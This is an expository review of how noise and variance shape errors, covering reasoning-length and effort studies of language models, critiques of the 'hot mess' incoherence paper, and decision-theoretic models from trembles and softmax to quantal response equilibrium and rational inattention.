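Here bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers across runs. Suppose three models estimate the value of route A, whose true value is 10.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Y | 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
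| Z | 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It doesn't measure the size of the error, so Z can have the highest possible incoherence and still be by far the most accurate of the three. If a new version of Y had a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, both parts of its error would have fallen, but its incoherence would have risen from 31% to 75%.

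The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 responses to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the split. Repeated responses differ partly because models choose tokens at random. On the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt.

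The share of error from variance was higher on questions that led the models to reason longer or take more actions. Because those questions were also harder, Hägele and colleagues split the responses to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a clearly higher share of error from variance, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Total error on the hardest questions still fell, but bias fell faster than variance. A similar pattern appeared in small models trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

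Larger thinking budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between longer and shorter responses to the same question, another sign that how long a model reasons and how large a budget it receives are not interchangeable.

Ensembling, which combines several responses, reduced incoherence more reliably. When the researchers averaged E responses from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. If Y averaged four independent estimates, for example, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its total error from 13 to 10. Averaging more estimates could not bring the error below 9. Ensembling is also harder when a model acts in the world, because the model often can't undo one attempt before making another.

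### Criticism of the bias and variance results

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the study used "incoherence" in a technical sense but drew conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. By the study's measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent, and a very capable model with tiny errors could be highly incoherent yet still pursue harmful goals effectively. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones.

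In the comments, the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of their claims about alignment were too strong. They revised the accompanying blog post to specify that they mean incoherence in errors. They maintained that the link between incoherence and length was extremely robust, and pointed out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. Those two were the imitation task and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI systems, so neither provides much evidence about how large language models fail.

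Another commenter noted that an agent may have good reason to randomise in a game, as Ann does in matching pennies. A measure that treated one move as correct would count her varied play as incoherent error, even if she was playing optimally.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of longer and shorter responses. On many questions, a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one can plausibly support any of them. Longer responses would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. The experiment cannot rule this out, so the correlation between length and inconsistency is better established than any claim that longer reasoning makes models inconsistent.

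*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the correlation but argues that at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies, contribute to the variance. High variance alone therefore does not show what went wrong.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced those tested in all three studies, and none of the research groups appears to have repeated its tests on models from mid or late 2026. Wu and colleagues could not properly test closed models because their developers do not let outsiders edit a reasoning trace in progress. Instead, they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thinking as part of the answer. The model also showed leakage and panic, but it performed much worse in this mode than it normally does.

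In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models released up to April 2026 on seven benchmarks, though not every model on each. Larger token budgets substantially improved scores in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and several other areas, but helped less on some benchmarks.

Those budgets covered whole runs, in which a model could use tools and submit many answers, so the results don't show what happens when one chain of thought gets longer. In one version of the experiment, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and stopped when it got one right, so a larger budget could never lower its score. This feedback gave the model a reliable way to recognise a good answer, which it lacked in the distractor task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns more generally against treating a longer chain,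 a vote among several answers and a search through partial solutions as the same use of a budget.

Developers also offer effort settings that make a model think more or less. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle spatial tasks, raising Claude Opus 5 from its lowest setting to its highest increased its success rate from 35.0% to 50.6% and the tokens it wrote per task from 73,200 to 249,900. The extra tokens brought the diminishing returns that Dean and Boddy described. For every 10,000 extra tokens, the success rate rose by about 1.6 percentage points between the low and medium settings, 1.2 between medium and high, and 0.6 between high and maximum.

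*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) also reports that greater reasoning effort helped Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on tests of scientific judgment, but used many more tokens. Models that are already accurate have less to gain. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tested how well models identify the meaning of a word in context, GPT-5.5 improved only from 95.0% to 95.6% between its lowest and highest effort settings. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano improved from 77.0% to 84.3%, while Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%.

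*Reveree* (2026) found lower success rates at higher effort settings on tasks that require working out how a program operates without its source code. An Opus model succeeded on 51.7% of a set of challenges at low effort, 48.3% at high effort and 44.8% at extra-high effort. These percentages match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29. If the set was that small, the decline could easily be due to chance.

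More thought is also a poor substitute for missing information, as it was for the doctor without a blood test. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on questions about collections of data. At high effort, the model answered 78% of the questions in one benchmark without using a tool to look at the data, and its accuracy was not clearly better than at the default setting. It answered 49% of the questions correctly when it used a tool and 20% when it did not, though the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

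## Noise added to decisions

Economists, psychologists and game theorists add randomness to the choices in their models of people, similar to the random choice of tokens in a language model. Unlike an agent that stops thinking early, a noisy agent may have all the time it needs and still make the wrong choice.

Noise can enter while the agent reasons about the value of its options, when it assigns those values, when it chooses among the options, or when it carries out its choice. Where the noise enters affects which mistakes the agent makes and how much it loses by them.

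### Trembles

In the simplest model, the agent works out the best option correctly but sometimes does something else, like a typist who hits the wrong key. With probability 1 − ε it takes the option it ranked first, and with probability ε it picks at random from all n options:

P(best option) = 1 − ε + ε/n

P(any other option) = ε/n

The random pick is sometimes the best option, which is why the first line includes ε/n. With ε at 0.3, the agent takes route A 80% of the time and routes B and C 10% of the time each.

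The probability of a tremble does not depend on the stakes, so the agent would take route C just as often if C were worth −1,000. That is plausible for slips of the hand and lapses of attention, but it fits people's choices between gambles poorly. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people faced the same pair of gambles twice. When the gambles had similar expected values, people reversed their choice about 25% of the time. When one gamble dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, they reversed their choice only 2.4% of the time in one study and 5.5% in another.

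Suppose a person has a fixed preference between two gambles but chooses the one she likes less with probability e on each occasion. If she chooses twice, her choices will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 25% implies that e is about 15%, and a rate of 2.4% implies that it is about 1%, so no single value of e can explain both rates.

### Softmax choice

Softmax choice makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability of taking option x is

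P(x) = exp(β × U(x)) / Σ exp(β × U(y))

where y runs over all the options and β is the inverse temperature. Dividing one option's probability by another's gives the odds between them:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × [U(A) − U(B)])

With β = 1, the agent takes A about 2.7 times as often as B, which is worth 1 less, and about 400 times as often as C, which is worth 6 less. The table compares this agent with one that takes A just as often but makes its mistakes by trembling.

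| Rule | A | B | C | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.002 | 0.28 |
| Tremble, ε = 0.405 | 0.135 + 0.595 = 0.730 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.95 |

Both agents make a decision error on 27% of trips, but the trembling agent loses more than three times as much, and almost all of its loss comes from route C. A researcher who recorded only how often each agent took the best route would miss this difference.

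If β is 0, the softmax agent takes each route a third of the time and loses 2.33 on average. If β is 3, it takes A 95% of the time and loses 0.05 on average. Language models usually pick tokens with the same formula, using the model's scores in place of utilities and a temperature equal to 1/β.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that close choices are noisier. In a classic study that Sanborn and colleagues describe, participants could accept or refuse a bet that they would beat a given hand at poker dice. Their choices became less consistent as the expected values of accepting and refusing got closer.

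### Noise in the values

A softmax agent knows that A is best and sometimes takes B anyway. In a random utility model, the agent always takes the option that looks best to it at the time, but its valuations fluctuate. It chooses the x with the highest

U(x) + e(x)

where e(x) is a random amount drawn afresh for each option and each choice. If the draws are independent and have a particular bell-like shape, the Gumbel distribution, this model gives exactly the same choice probabilities as softmax.

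The Gumbel distribution has a longer tail on the right than on the left. With a spread set by β, the probability that e(x) is below z is exp(−exp(−βz)). To see why it leads to softmax, convert each noisy value into an imaginary finishing time:

T(x) = exp(−β × [U(x) + e(x)])

A higher noisy value gives an earlier finish, so the agent chooses whichever option finishes first. Substituting the Gumbel formula gives the probability that x is still running at time t:

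P(T(x) > t) = exp(−r(x) × t), where r(x) = exp(β × U(x))

This formula describes the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate r(x), such as the decay of a radioactive atom. If several atoms have different decay rates, the chance that a given one decays first is its share of the total rate. The chance that x finishes first is therefore r(x) / Σ r(y), which is the softmax formula.

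Other kinds of noise give slightly different results. If the agent chooses only between A and B, it takes A 73% of the time under Gumbel noise with β = 1 and 71% of the time under normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. Telling these apart would take very many choices. Softmax and random utility with Gumbel noise can't be told apart from choices at all, because they give the same probabilities.

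The two models still differ in what they imply about error. Economists often treat e(x) as a part of the agent's taste that they can't observe, such as a passing wish for a view of the river. An agent that takes B for the view makes no decision error. If e(x) is a fault in the agent's valuation, taking B is a mistake. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, note that these models appeal to policymakers because they split behaviour into preferences to satisfy and errors to ignore. An observer can't tell the two apart from the choices alone.

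### The unit of utility

An agent with utilities of 100, 90 and 40 for the three routes has the same preferences as one with 10, 9 and 4. A tremble gives both agents the same choice probabilities because it depends only on which option ranks first. Under softmax with β = 1, however, the agent with the larger numbers takes A 99.995% of the time, compared with 73% for the other. A modeller who multiplies the utilities by 10 has to divide β by 10 to keep the behaviour the same. Adding 100 to every utility doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between utilities.

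A researcher can therefore infer only the product of β and the utilities from people's choices. If one person takes the best route more often than another, she may be less prone to error or she may care more about the difference between the routes. To compare β between two people or two tasks, the researcher has to measure utility on a common scale, such as money, and assume that a dollar has the same utility for everyone.

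### Red buses and blue buses

Under softmax, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the values of those two options. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this property the basis of a theory of choice in 1959, but it leads to strange results when options are similar.

In an example that the economist Daniel McFadden made famous, a commuter who likes a car and a red bus equally takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Since all three options have the same value, softmax gives each a probability of 1/3, so the commuter's chance of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But a choice of bus colours should not affect how often she drives, so one would expect her to drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

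The same thing happens on the routes. If a mapmaker lists route B twice under different names, a softmax agent with β = 1 takes A only 58% of the time instead of 73%. Many bad options can also outweigh a good one. If there are 500 routes worth 4 instead of just one such route, the agent takes one of them on 48% of its trips. A modeller using softmax has to decide what counts as a separate option, and that decision affects how often the model errs.

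In the random utility version, the fault comes from giving each bus its own independent noise, so the blue bus gets an extra chance to look better than the car. But a commuter who dislikes buses one morning will dislike both colours. Transport economists often deal with this by correlating the noise on similar options, which the modeller has to group. In nested logit models, for example, a traveller in effect chooses first between car and bus, then between buses.

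### Noise and risk aversion

The arbitrary unit of utility causes a subtler problem when researchers use noisy choices to measure how much people dislike risk. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2018, considered a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. They used a standard formula for the utility of m dollars:

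u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1 − ω)

Here ω measures risk aversion. It is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payment and higher for people who avoid risk more. When ω is 1, the formula becomes log(m). People with ω below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and everyone else prefers the $5.

The probability of taking the gamble should fall as ω rises. With softmax and β = 1, it falls at first, from 87% when ω is 0 to 22% when ω is 0.75, but then rises to 33% when ω is 2 and 44% when ω is 5. An extremely cautious person would therefore choose a gamble she strongly dislikes over $5 almost half the time. This happens because the utility formula gives smaller and smaller numbers as ω grows. When ω is 5, every payment from $1 upwards has a utility between −0.25 and 0, and such small differences have little effect on the softmax probabilities.

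A researcher who sees someone take the gamble a third of the time therefore can't tell whether that person's ω is 0.32 or 2. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that this problem arises for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank, under both this formula and another common one. The result holds for any independent, identically distributed noise on the utilities.

They recommended adding the noise to ω instead. In this random parameter model, a person's risk aversion varies from choice to choice, and she takes the gamble whenever ω is below 0.19. More cautious people therefore always take it less often. With logistic noise and β = 1, someone with an average ω of 0.32 takes the gamble 47% of the time, and someone with an average of 2 takes it 14% of the time.

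The random parameter model also handles dominated gambles better than softmax. A 15% chance of £30 with a 10% chance of £10 is better than a 10% chance of £30 with a 15% chance of £10, whatever one's attitude to risk. The expected values are £5.50 and £4.50, so softmax with β = 1, applied to pounds, gives the worse gamble a 27% chance of being chosen. The random parameter model gives it no chance. People do occasionally choose it, so a modeller might add a small tremble to account for slips.

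Apesteguia and Ballester applied both models to an earlier experiment with 253 participants. The average estimate of risk aversion, ω, was 0.66 with noise on the utilities and 0.75 with noise on risk aversion, which is 14% higher. Among the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, a 28% difference. These gaps fit the expectation that noise on utilities makes estimates too low, but they do not prove that the higher estimates are right, because the participants' true risk aversion is unknown.

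Keffert and Schweizer accept the criticism of adding noise to expected utilities, but think it is too strict to require that the probability of choosing the riskier gamble always fall as people become more cautious. Suppose one gamble pays $10 or $50 with equal chances, and another replaces the $50 with an even chance of $40 or $60. A moderately cautious person prefers the first. An extremely cautious person looks almost entirely at the worst outcome, which is $10 in both, so she is nearly indifferent. If noise matters more when preferences are weak, she should choose nearly at random, and a model that predicts this is not at fault.

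They propose measuring the strength of a preference in money and adding noise to that measure. For a choice between a gamble and a certain payment, one can use the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person would consider just as good. In the earlier example, this is $3.89 when ω is 0.32 and $1.11 when ω is 2. Softmax on these dollar amounts gives a 25% chance of taking the gamble in the first case and 2% in the second. Certainty equivalents do not always work for choices between two risky gambles, so Keffert and Schweizer use a more general kind of premium for those choices.

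They also found that part of the trouble comes from assuming that everyone has the same amount of noise. When they estimated the noise separately for each person, the model with noise on expected utilities mostly agreed with the random parameter model. Using one figure for everybody compressed people's estimated risk aversion into a narrow range.

### Mistakes in games

A player's mistakes change what the other players should do. Game theorists usually start from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a button, and each wins a point if both press. If neither intends to press, neither can gain by pressing alone, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, though a peculiar one.

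In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a test that rules it out. Suppose Bob's hand may tremble, so that he presses by accident with a small probability ε. Pressing is now worth ε to Ann and not pressing is worth nothing, so she should press however small ε is. An equilibrium passes Selten's test if there is some way to shrink everyone's trembles towards zero while each player's strategy remains a best reply to the others' trembling strategies. The trembles help to choose among equilibria for players who don't err, and they disappear at the end of the calculation.

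Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey kept the mistakes in. In the most common form of their quantal response equilibrium, which they introduced in 1995, each player uses softmax:

P(x) = exp(β × EU(x, Q)) / Σ exp(β × EU(y, Q))

Here Q is the other player's set of choice probabilities, which comes from the same formula applied to P. Each player's errors affect the value of the other's options, and each has correct expectations about the other's errors. The equilibrium is a fixed point, a pair P and Q that the two formulas return unchanged. At β = 0 both players choose at random, and as β grows their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

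*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 2001) reports an experiment that shows why this can be useful. Participants played one-shot versions of matching pennies. Ann again wins if the coins match, and in the basic version the winner gets 80 and the loser 40. In the second version, Ann gets 320 instead of 80 for matching on heads, and in the third she gets 44. Bob's payoffs are the same in all three versions.

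In a Nash equilibrium, Ann has to play heads half the time in every version, because any other mixture would give Bob a reason to favour one side. Her own prize affects only Bob's play. In the second version, he plays heads with the probability q that makes her indifferent:

320q + 40(1 − q) = 40q + 80(1 − q)

so q is 1/8. The table compares this prediction with a quantal response equilibrium, using the payoffs as utilities and a β of 0.05 throughout, and with what people did.

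| Ann's prize for matching on heads | Nash: Ann heads, Bob heads | Quantal response: Ann, Bob | Observed: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 48%, 48% |
| 320 | 50%, 12.5% | 82%, 22% | 96%, 16% |
| 44 | 50%, 91% | 36%, 64% | 8%, 80% |

The second row shows how the fixed point works. If Bob plays heads 22% of the time, heads is worth 30 more to Ann than tails, and softmax makes her play it 82% of the time. If she does that, tails is worth about 25 more to Bob than heads, and softmax makes him play heads 22% of the time.

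Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of every departure from Nash, but the people in Ann's position reacted more strongly to her prize than it predicts for any β. The model's predicted share of heads for Ann is never above about 85% in the second version or below about 35% in the third. This may be partly because the model assumes correct expectations, and strangers who play once have no chance to learn each other's error rates.

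### Can the noise explain everything?

Softmax is only one way to model the noise, and other choices may fit better. However, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok, 2008) showed that without enough restrictions on the noise, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any single simultaneous-move game, so no pattern could refute it.

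For example, suppose one option is worth 1 more than another, but a player chooses it only 10% of the time. A modeller can reproduce this by adding noise to the difference in value, where the noise is −2 nine times in ten and +18 once in ten. The noise averages zero, but it makes the better option look worse 90% of the time. Choosing noise this way for each player makes the model fit perfectly.

In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had replied to an earlier version of this argument. They required players to choose better options more often than worse ones, and to choose an option more often when its payoff rises. The noise in the example violates the first condition. Under that condition, if Ann plays heads more than half the time in the version of matching pennies with the prize of 320, Bob must play heads more than 12.5% but less than 50% of the time.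 Ann can't play heads less than half the time, because Bob would then favour heads, which would make heads better for her too.

These conditions rule out about 81% of the square formed by plotting every possible pair of frequencies. The observed frequencies of 96% and 16% fall in the remaining 19%. A modeller can make the test stricter by fixing β in one game and using it to predict play in another, as in the table. Ann's 8% would then rule out the softmax version but not the more general version.

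### Where human noise arises

All of these models take the agent's reasoning as given and add noise to its results. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) tested whether the noise arises in the reasoning itself. Participants saw sequences of 2 to 16 striped patterns, called cards, at about three a second, and had to say which of two decks the cards came from. Cards from the two decks tended to tilt in different directions, but the tilts varied so much that a single card was weak evidence. A harder version had three decks.

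An ideal observer scores how strongly each card favours one deck over the other, adds up the scores and picks the deck with the higher total. Selection noise affects this total once, after the last card. Inference noise, which arises when a person interprets a card or adds its score to the running total, enters with every card. After n cards, the variance of the noise is therefore

n × σ²(inference) + σ²(selection)

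where the two σ² terms are the variances of a single dose of each. Going from 2 cards to 16 multiplies the first part by eight and leaves the second unchanged. The researchers found that the variability of choices grew almost in a straight line with the number of cards, so selection noise alone could not explain it.

Sensory noise also enters with every card, but it could explain the mistakes only if participants needed tilts to be about 19 degrees apart to distinguish them with two decks and 23 degrees apart with three, although the cards were of the same kind. In a second experiment, a tone sometimes signalled that participants should judge only the last card. On these trials they could distinguish tilts 2.4 degrees apart, whereas sensory noise could explain their mistakes on whole sequences only if their threshold were 21 degrees.

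Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted a model with sensory, inference and selection noise. In the fitted model, inference noise accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second, while selection noise accounted for 5.5% and 3.2%. In simulations of the first experiment, inference noise alone produced suboptimal choices on 13% of trials, compared with 3% for selection noise and 2% for sensory noise.

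In a third experiment, the researchers showed every sequence twice without telling the participants. A participant with a fixed bias would give the same answer both times, even if it was wrong, while one with random noise might change her answer. Fixed biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards, accounted for about a third of the departure from ideal choice. The other two-thirds was unsystematic, and almost all of it came from inference. With two decks, participants lost 29% of the information in each card to this noise.

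Beck and colleagues had attributed most of this sort of variability to wrong assumptions, but these could explain the unsystematic two-thirds only by magnifying the small amount of sensory noise. A bias that drifted during the session would also look like noise. The researchers checked for drift by comparing the two halves of the experiment, and by comparing repetitions close together with repetitions far apart. They found no significant difference in either case.

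These results make β harder to interpret. If all the noise arises in inference, its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of cards. Fitting a softmax model to the final choice would then give a β about 2.8 times as high for 2 cards as for 16, for the same person in the same session. The measured β would partly reflect how much reasoning the task required.

Results from other tasks are less clear. Acerbi and colleagues had 24 people guess which of 100 dots was a hidden target, using a noisy cue and the pattern of the dots. They rejected the theory that people choose each place with the probability that it is correct, which is equivalent to softmax on the logarithm of the probability with β = 1. Their best model included occasional lapses, which resemble trembles, but with this experiment they could not distinguish noise in inference from noise in selection. Sanborn and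 colleagues also cite a study of visual search in which sensory noise made up a larger share of the total noise when participants had little time to look.

### Noise that people overlook

A person who knows how noisy her reasoning is can partly make up for it by relying more on other information. Herce Castañón and colleagues found that people often fail to do this. Their 128 participants saw eight striped patches for 150 milliseconds and judged whether the average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of horizontal. The researchers made the patches either hard to see, by making them faint, or hard to average, by varying their angles widely. Each change lowered accuracy by about 12%.

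In the first two experiments, participants sometimes received a cue indicating that one answer had a 75% chance of being right. Faint patches and varied angles reduced accuracy equally, so participants should have relied more on the cue in both cases. They relied on it more when the patches were faint but less when the angles varied. In the second experiment, they were also more confident when the angles varied than when the patches were faint, though no more accurate.

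In the third experiment, participants could decline to answer and instead take a 75% chance of the reward for a correct answer. They should have declined whenever they were less than 75% sure. They chose to answer more often when the angles varied than when the patches were faint, although they were equally accurate in both conditions when they had to answer.

Participants did notice the variety. In the fourth experiment, they correctly said whether the angles varied on 76% of the trials that asked about it, and they underused the cue even on those trials. They also do not seem to have averaged only a few of the patches. If they had, arrays of four should have been easier than arrays of eight, but accuracy in the sixth experiment was the same for both. A model in which people allow for noise in what they see but not in how they combine it fitted the results better than one in which they allow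 for both.

Ignoring the noise adds a second loss to the first. Suppose a participant's noisy average suggests clockwise, the cue gives anticlockwise a 75% chance, and averages like hers are right 70% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 0.78

so clockwise has a 44% chance of being right and she should follow the cue. If she believes that her averages are right 80% of the time, she calculates a 57% chance for clockwise and goes against the cue. She then applies the rule for combining evidence perfectly and makes a specification error about herself.

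## Noise as the best response to costly deliberation

In the models described so far, an agent with less noise would make better choices. But if choosing more reliably uses resources, and the objective includes a penalty for using them, random choice can be the best policy available. Economists and AI researchers have derived softmax choice this way from several different assumptions about the penalty.

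### The free energy functional

Suppose an agent has a default, a probability Q(x) of taking each option if it doesn't deliberate. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x). The free energy functional is the expected utility of the new policy minus a cost for moving away from the default:

F(P) = Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × D(P, Q)

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The penalty per nat is 1/β, so the penalty for deliberation is small when β is large. The term "free energy" comes from physics, where it means the part of a system's energy that can do useful work.

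The table gives the value of four policies for the routes worth 10, 9 and 4, with a default of 1/3 for each route and β = 1.

| Policy | Expected utility | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | 7.67 | 0 | 7.67 |
| Always take A | 10 | 1.10 | 8.90 |
| Take A and B half the time each | 9.50 | 0.41 | 9.09 |
| Softmax (A 73%, B 26.8%, C 0.2%) | 9.72 | 0.50 | 9.22 |

Always taking A yields 0.28 more expected utility than softmax but loses about 0.6 more to deliberation. The softmax agent takes a worse route on 27% of its trips, yet no other policy has a higher net value.

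To see why, write down the softmax formula with each option weighted by its default probability:

P*(x) = Q(x) × exp(β × U(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(y) × exp(β × U(y))

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

U(x) = (1/β) × (log[P*(x) / Q(x)] + log Z)

If we substitute this for U(x) in the functional, Q cancels out and leaves

F(P) = (1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × D(P, P*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when P is P*. The weighted softmax is therefore the single best policy. In the example, the first term is 9.22, and always taking A gives 0.32 less.

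Mixing can help here because the information cost, unlike expected utility, is not linear in the probabilities. The information cost is 1.10 for always taking A and for always taking B, but 0.41 for an even mixture of the two.

With a uniform default, P* is ordinary softmax, which never makes a worse option more likely than a better one, but other defaults can. Suppose habit gives the agent a default of 80% for C and 10% for each of the others. With β = 1 it takes C on 1.4% of its trips, but with β = 0.2 it takes C on 57%. The default also removes the problem of the red and blue buses, provided that an option and its duplicate split the option's original default probability. If a mapmaker lists route B twice and each entry has a default of 1/6, the agent still takes A 73% of the time.

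The choice among the three routes has a net value of 9.22 to the agent. If offered a single route worth 9.3 instead, the agent should accept, even though the route it would pick from the three is worth 9.72 on average.

### Choosing by proposal and rejection

An agent can follow this policy without calculating any of these quantities. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure called rejection sampling. The agent draws an option from its default and accepts it with probability

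exp(β × [U(x) − best U])

If it rejects the option, it draws again. With β = 1, it always accepts route A, accepts B 37% of the time and C 0.25% of the time. Because it draws the three equally often, it ends up choosing them in the ratio of these acceptance rates, which is the softmax ratio.

A proposal has a (1 + 0.368 + 0.002) / 3 = 46% chance of acceptance, so the agent needs about 2.2 proposals on average. At β = 0, it accepts the first proposal. As β grows, it becomes less likely to accept anything but A, and the average approaches 3.

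Three proposals take no less work than evaluating all three routes, but the number of proposals needed depends on how the utilities are spread, not on how many options there are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. For utilities like these, the formula gives about 19 proposals and an average utility of 0.89 when β is 10, and about 199 proposals and an average utility of 0.99 when β is 100. Several processors can also examine proposals at the same time, because the agent can accept an option without comparing it with the others.

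The agent must know the best available utility before it has found the option that provides it. If it sets its target too high, at 12 instead of 10, it makes the same choices but takes longer, needing about 16 proposals. If it sets its target too low, its choices change. With a target of 9, it accepts A and B whenever they come up and chooses them equally often, much like Simon's satisficer with an aspiration level of 9.

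### Interruption as a hidden cost

An agent that tried to work out the best β would face a regress, because deciding how much to think also takes thought. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent ignores the costs of deliberation. It tries to maximise U, runs out of resources unexpectedly, and acts on whatever policy it has reached. To an outside observer, it appears to have maximised U − C, where C is a cost it never considered.

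In the formal version, the agent solves a series of problems, U − C₁, U − C₂ and so on, in order of increasing penalty. Nature has secretly picked one of the penalties and stops the agent when it solves that problem. The problems might be free energy problems with rising β, in which case an agent stopped later would take route A more often.

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2018) gives the same account of interruption. It also proves that maximising free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who can change the agent's payoffs, subject to a penalty. The adversary does best by making all the options equally valuable. In the example, it subtracts 0.78 from A and adds 0.22 to B and 5.22 to C, so each is worth 9.22 and the agent has no reason to change its mixture.

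Any policy maximises U − C for some C, so the substantive claim about interrupted policies is that C is a divergence from a fixed default, multiplied by a single constant. Some interrupted procedures do not fit this form. Suppose an agent draws routes at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best one so far. If it has to stop after three draws, it takes A with probability 19/27, B with probability 7/27 and C with probability 1/27. With a uniform default, the odds of A over B imply a β of 1.0, but the odds of A over C imply a β of 0.49. A different default could fit these figures, but it would not also fit an agent that stops after two draws. The agent only checks which route is better, so the size of the difference does not affect its choices.

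### The cost of learning and the cost of control

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, *American Economic Review*, 2015) models an agent that does not know what its options are worth but can study them in any way it likes before choosing. A hiring firm, for example, can decide how long to interview each candidate and what to ask. The cost of studying is proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log M when there are M equally likely possibilities. The agent then takes the option with the highest expected value given what it has learned.

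The probability that it takes x when the true values are U is

P(x | U) = P₀(x) × exp(β × U(x)) / Σ P₀(y) × exp(β × U(y))

where 1/β is the price of a nat and P₀(x) is how often the agent takes x on average over all the situations it might face. The default is now part of the solution instead of an assumption. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, show how this relates to the free energy functional. If an agent can pick one default for many situations, the best default is its own average policy. The average divergence then equals the mutual information between situation and choice, which is the cost that Matějka and McKay use.

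In the example of the new towns, the agent can't tell beforehand which route is which, so P₀ is 1/3 for each. With β = 1, the agent again takes the best route 73% of the time, for a net value of 9.22. But given what it has learned, the route it takes has an expected value of 9.72 and each of the others 6.64. Taking a worse route is therefore a bad outcome but not a decision error, unless we count facts the agent could have looked up as information it already had.

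Prior beliefs matter more when the options look different. Suppose route B is certainly worth 9, and A is worth 10 if a bridge is open and 3 if it is closed. The agent thinks the bridge is open nine days in ten. With β = 1, it takes A on 94% of the days when the bridge is open and 1.3% of the days when it is closed. If the penalty per nat is ten times as large, the agent does best to learn nothing and take A every day, so it chooses wrongly whenever the bridge is closed.

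A rationally inattentive agent ignores duplicate options if it knows beforehand that they have the same value, so the blue bus does not affect how often it drives. Matějka and McKay also show that a new option can make the agent more likely to choose an old one, which no random utility model allows. This can happen because the new option gives the agent a reason to gather information that sometimes favours the old one.

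Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, model an agent that knows what it wants but must make an effort to carry out its decision, like someone trying to steady a trembling hand. They subtract the disutility of this effort from expected utility and derive its form from axioms. As Gottwald and Braun summarise them, the axioms require that eliminating more uncertainty have greater disutility, and that dividing a decision into stages leave the total disutility unchanged. The disutility is then a divergence, so the best policy is again a weighted softmax.

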